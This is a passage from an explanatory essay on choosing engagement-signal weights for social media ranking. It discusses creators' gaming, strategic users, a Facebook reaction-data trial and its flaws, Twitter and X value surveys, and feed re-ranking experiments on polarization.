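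In equilibrium, higher-quality items tend to contain more tricks, a pattern that Immorlica and colleagues also found in Twitter data. The threat of being skipped helps explain this pattern, because a creator who adds tricks has to add quality to keep the audience. It also helps explain their most surprising result, that making tricks harder to produce can lower the average quality of what users consume. Creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them.

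This doesn't mean that platforms should make gaming easy. Quality in this model is only one part of what users experience, and a high-quality item full of tricks can still be unpleasant. Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than choosing at random among the items they would not skip. But the earlier result complicates the case for hard-to-fake signals and for secrecy. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing a platform's ranking metric, which presumably makes gaming easier, may raise the average quality of what people consume. X's release of its weights could have that effect if creators on X face the trade-off in the model.

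YouTube's change shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of effort. A creator can get more watch time by making a better video or by exploiting the viewer's temptation to watch a little longer. Immorlica and colleagues use this as one of their examples. Whether a signal deserves more weight then depends on which kind of effort it encourages, but the matrix $A$ contains only the cost of effort.

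### When users act strategically too

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) gives an example of the user behaviour that the model leaves out. A user would enjoy a cat video but fears that Instagram will then show her nothing else. If she thinks the system counts likes but not viewing time, she may watch the video without liking it. Another user with the same tastes but a different idea of how the algorithm works may skip it.

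Such behaviour changes how faithful a signal is. The reader from earlier likes 8% of the articles she values and 1% of those she would regret. If she withholds half of her likes on the articles she values to avoid getting too many similar ones, the gap shrinks from seven percentage points to three. A platform could measure the new gap and lower the weight on likes, but she might then like articles more freely, which would change the gap again. The user-optimal formula treats faithfulness as fixed, but here it depends partly on the weights.

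Strategic users don't necessarily make recommendations worse. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user avoids clicking on a few comedy videos she enjoys because they are unlike the rest of her favourites and her clicks would mislead the platform about her tastes. Both she and the platform end up better off, because her clicks reveal more about what she wants overall, though less about those particular videos.

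Researchers disagree about how common strategic behaviour by users is. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that it will be "relatively limited", partly because few people will put much thought into it. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) asked 100 users of recommendation platforms whether they had ever interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Thirty-two said they had. The sample is small and the question doesn't measure how often they do it, but influencing other people's feeds takes more thought than adjusting one's own.

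Fedorova and colleagues also study users who act together, such as readers on TikTok who promote books by marginalised authors. In their model, a platform with limited data learns the tastes of the majority and recommends popular items to everyone. If enough majority users engage with a niche item, the platform starts to recommend it to the minority who want it. The majority's engagement has to be strong enough for the platform to detect, but not so strong that it misclassifies the majority users as members of the minority.

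They tested the idea by training a recommender on readers' real choices from the book site Goodreads, then training others on data altered so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books also added niche titles. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. Yet many of the added interactions were with books those readers had not chosen for themselves. A platform that measured faithfulness by asking them what they valued would find the signal less faithful and cut its weight, even though the signal was helping the recommender serve other people.

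## What happened when the weights were tried on Facebook data?

Milli and colleagues used their formula to rank links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They report that its weights gave users more value, less misinformation and better sources than two alternatives. The finding on value is less convincing than the other two because they measured value through Facebook's "love" reaction, using a measure that favours links with large audiences.

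### How the trial worked

The data came from a collaboration between Facebook and Social Science One, an academic organisation. They cover about 70 million URLs, each shared publicly at least 100 times between 2017 and 2022. For each URL, the dataset lists how many people in each demographic group viewed it and how many chose each of six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry). Each monthly ranking in the trial included only URLs with at least 100,000 views that month. This left far fewer URLs than the full dataset, but they accounted for about 90% of all URL views.

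Milli and colleagues counted one "love" as one unit of value. They set the value-faithfulness of every reaction equal to its correlation with "love" across the rows of the dataset, where each row is one URL in one demographic group. If $y_{ui}$ is the number of times people gave URL $u$ reaction $i$, the URL's total value is

$$V_u = \sum_i y_{ui}\,\widehat{VF}_i .$$

The ranking also required the probability that a viewer would give each reaction. This would normally be the number of reactions divided by the number of views, but Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. The noise had a standard deviation of 2,228 for views, 22 for likes and 10 for each of the other reactions, so some counts were negative and some URLs had more likes than views. Milli and colleagues therefore used Deming regression, which fits a line when both variables contain errors of known size.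 For each URL, they fitted a line relating reactions to views across demographic groups and used its slope as the estimated probability.

To measure how noisy these estimates were, Milli, Pierson and Garg took 1,000 URLs and drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement from the original data). They recalculated the probabilities for each sample and averaged the variance across URLs. They then used one month's weights to rank the next month's URLs, in the same order for every user.

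| Weighting | How it sets the weights | Reactions with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| User-optimal | correlation with "love" divided by variance | love and wow |
| VF-only | correlation with "love" | love and like |
| Facebook | 1 for a like, 5 for any other reaction | all except like, at 19% each |

The last weighting is a simplified version of Facebook's formula, which used many other signals besides these six.

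### The results

The user-optimal weights did best on all three outcomes, but the text gives no effect sizes. It refers to a chart for the gain in user value, but the chart's caption lists only the weights, the amount of misinformation and domain quality.

The measure of misinformation came from Facebook's third-party fact-checkers, who had rated only some of the URLs. The domain quality score combined several expert ratings of news sites on criteria such as accuracy and transparency. Neither measure was used to set the weights, so the method did not guarantee the improvements.

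It is not very surprising that the user-optimal weights beat Facebook's, which gave an angry reaction as much weight as a "love". It is more interesting that they also beat the VF-only weights, because both sets start from the same correlations. The main difference is that the user-optimal weights favour "wow" over "like", and the trial does not show why that reduced misinformation.

### Problems with the measure of value

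Milli and colleagues call their use of "love" illustrative. Nobody asked the users whether they were glad to have seen the links, and people can love a story that flatters their side without thinking it worthwhile on reflection. The trial also uses the correlations with "love" both to set the weights and to define success, so it cannot show that users got more of what they value.

The correlations also partly measure audience size, since a link that more people see tends to collect more of every reaction. Even if the fraction of viewers who love a link is unrelated to the fraction who react angrily, the numbers of loves and angry reactions can be strongly correlated. The correlation is 0.78, for example, if the standard deviation of views is three times their mean and that of each fraction is half its mean. Correlating the fractions instead of the raw counts would remove most of this effect.

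Audience size causes another problem in the trial's comparison of the rankings, because the ranking score uses the probability of each reaction but the value of a URL uses the number of reactions. If loves were the only reaction, and one link had 3,000 from 100,000 views while another had 10,000 from a million, the VF-only weights would rank the first link higher, since 3% of its viewers loved it compared with 1% for the second. But the second would count as more than three times as valuable in the trial. Milli and colleagues write that the VF-only weights would maximise value by definition if there were no noise, but in this example they would not. The user-optimal weights may have won partly by favouring links with larger audiences, not by handling noise better.

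The weights may also be wrong. In the theorem, faithfulness is a gap between two predictions, so common reactions usually have larger gaps as well as larger variances. A correlation can't exceed 1, however common the reaction is, so dividing it by the variance penalises common reactions too heavily.

As an invented example, suppose 2% of viewers like a link, 0.2% love it, and a demographic group has 20,000 views. The privacy noise alone makes the variance of the estimated like rate about 21 times that of the love rate. If the gap between better and worse links is ten times as large for likes as for loves, the theorem gives likes about half the weight of loves, while the trial's method gives them at most a twenty-first of that weight. This may be why the user-optimal weights favoured "wow" over "like". Facebook's own data would not have the privacy noise, so its best weights could be quite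 different.

The trial was also an easier test than a live feed. Milli and colleagues used weights from the previous month, but they estimated the reaction probabilities from the same month's data that they used to measure value. They explain that predicting engagement was not their focus. The links had already received at least 100,000 views under Facebook's own ranking, so the trial only reordered links that Facebook had shown widely.

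### Better ways to measure the three properties

For value-faithfulness, Milli and colleagues recommend surveys that ask users whether they valued particular items. YouTube already uses surveys to estimate what it calls "valued watch time."

The paper's appendix gives a formula for value-faithfulness based on the survey answers, but it divides a signal's counts on valued and unvalued items by the total number of surveyed items instead of the number of each kind. For example, the reader who clicks on 30% of the articles she values and 28% of those she would regret might value 200 out of 1,000 surveyed articles. She would then click on 60 of those and 224 of the other 800. The correct gap is two percentage points in favour of the articles she values, but the printed formula gives minus 16.4 points, which wrongly suggests that she tends to click on articles she doesn't value. The formula gives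 the right relative sizes for different signals' gaps only if users value exactly half of the surveyed items.

To estimate noise, a platform can train its prediction model on many bootstrap samples of past behaviour and measure how much the predictions vary. This would take a lot of computation for a very large model, but it needs no new data from users.

Platforms could assess strategy-robustness by running A/B tests on producers instead of interviewing them, but these tests could interfere with the ones they run on users. Producers also compete for the same places in the feed, so a change that helps one group affects the other. Milli and colleagues suggest monitoring domain quality and misinformation instead, since weights that favour poor sources probably encourage people to produce more low-quality content. By that reasoning, the Facebook results are mildly encouraging about producers,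 though only indirectly.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Using "love" to interpret the other reactions is a simplified version of a method that Milli, Belli and Hardt used in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020). They started from an "anchor", a signal whose relation to value they thought they knew. They applied the method to algorithmically chosen Twitter notifications, using three days of data from millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the notification.

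The method uses how other behaviours occur together with the anchor to estimate what they indicate about value. It needs a Bayesian network (a diagram of which behaviours depend on which others) and estimates of how often people open notifications they value and how often they open ones they don't. To make these estimates, Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications sent at random with those chosen by the algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's.

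In the final model, a click implied a 65% chance that the user valued the notification, watching a video 77% and replying 93%. Retweeting was stronger evidence than replying. These results depended heavily on the diagram. In an earlier version, a click implied only a 32% chance, below the starting assumption of 50%. People often opened a notification before pressing "See less often", so looking at it counted as evidence that they didn't value it. Adding a link from opening and clicking to the button corrected this.

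Value-faithfulness depends on how common a behaviour is as well as on these percentages. Suppose people click on 10% of notifications, reply to 0.5%, and value half of all notifications. Based on the model's percentages, the click rate would be about six percentage points higher for valued notifications than for unvalued ones, and the reply rate less than one point higher. Clicks are therefore the more faithful signal in the sense used in Theorem 4.1, even though a reply is stronger evidence that someone values a notification.

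Milli, Belli and Hardt checked whether the results were plausible, but did not compare them with users' own judgements. They also warned against assuming that a like means a user values something, because people on Twitter sometimes liked a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. The "love" reaction needs a similar check before anyone uses it as an anchor.

### Asking Twitter users what they want to see

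For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets in the user's normal feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

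Users liked tweets in Twitter's engagement-based feed slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Tweets in the engagement-based feed also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Engagement therefore seems to be a worse guide to what users want in politics than on other topics, and using one set of weights for every topic could hide that difference.

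The researchers then ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards opponents. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing users more from their own side.

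This test had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. It also had a survey answer for every tweet, which a platform never has. Platforms train models to predict survey answers, and those predictions are noisy because few people answer surveys. Experts from seven platforms nevertheless agreed at a workshop that using such surveys in ranking can help keep users.

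An earlier experiment suggests why that might happen. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose items that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more, but recommendations based on their ideal preferences left them feeling better off and more willing to use the service again.

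### Replies and personal values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's broader values, such as tradition, caring and personal achievement. They surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then measured which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

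Posts from accounts that users followed matched those users' values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A second study also found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

The results for individual signals are the most relevant to choosing weights. The table shows how closely the values in the posts people engaged with matched their own values.

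| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats often reply to posts they disagree with, and that X then shows them more such posts because it gives replies a high weight. The 2023 version of *Choosing the Right Weights* also guessed that replies were the least faithful of these signals, though it ranked likes above reposts.

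The evidence on replies is thin. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, which would be about 65. The study was observational, and its authors say that experiments still need to test their explanation. A reader can also find a post worth seeing without sharing its values, such as a good argument from the other side.

Some of the same researchers have let people weight values directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 141 and 250 participants, whose choices produced feeds very different from the usual engagement-based ones. Participants could recognise the resulting feed 72.6% of the time when they adjusted one value but 61.5% of the time when they adjusted several, so a feed can follow someone's stated weights without the person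 noticing much difference.

### Experiments that re-rank live feeds

Browser extensions now let researchers change people's feeds without a platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this for 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents, and the extension moved them up or down. This in effect added a new signal to X's ranking with a very large positive or negative weight.

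An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that moving such posts down for a week reduced people's exposure to them by 91% and made people feel 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The 95% confidence interval for that change ran from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Showing people more of these posts made them feel 2.5 points colder.

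The researchers found no significant change in engagement, but the experiment might have missed a moderate drop. When the extension moved hostile posts down, people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%.

A larger experiment found smaller effects on attitudes. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge announced the results of a six-month trial with 9,386 people. The trial compared five alternative rankings with the usual feeds on three platforms, which Stafford identifies in *Another algorithm is possible* as Facebook, X and Reddit. One alternative added news from varied sources, while another promoted posts that people in both parties were likely to approve of.

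On average, the alternatives reduced an index of political polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations. Active use rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, so the announcement's title is too optimistic about two of the three platforms. People also reported more negative experiences on social media, although the designers meant the changes to be beneficial.

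These experiments changed feeds based on the content of posts, without adjusting the weights on likes or replies. They show that ranking can affect attitudes, but they don't show whether the user-optimal formula would give people more of what they value.

Testing new weights on existing users may also miss effects that an earlier ranking has had on them. Science Media Centre España's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers assigned nearly 5,000 people to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions to the right, but switching away from it did not move them back.
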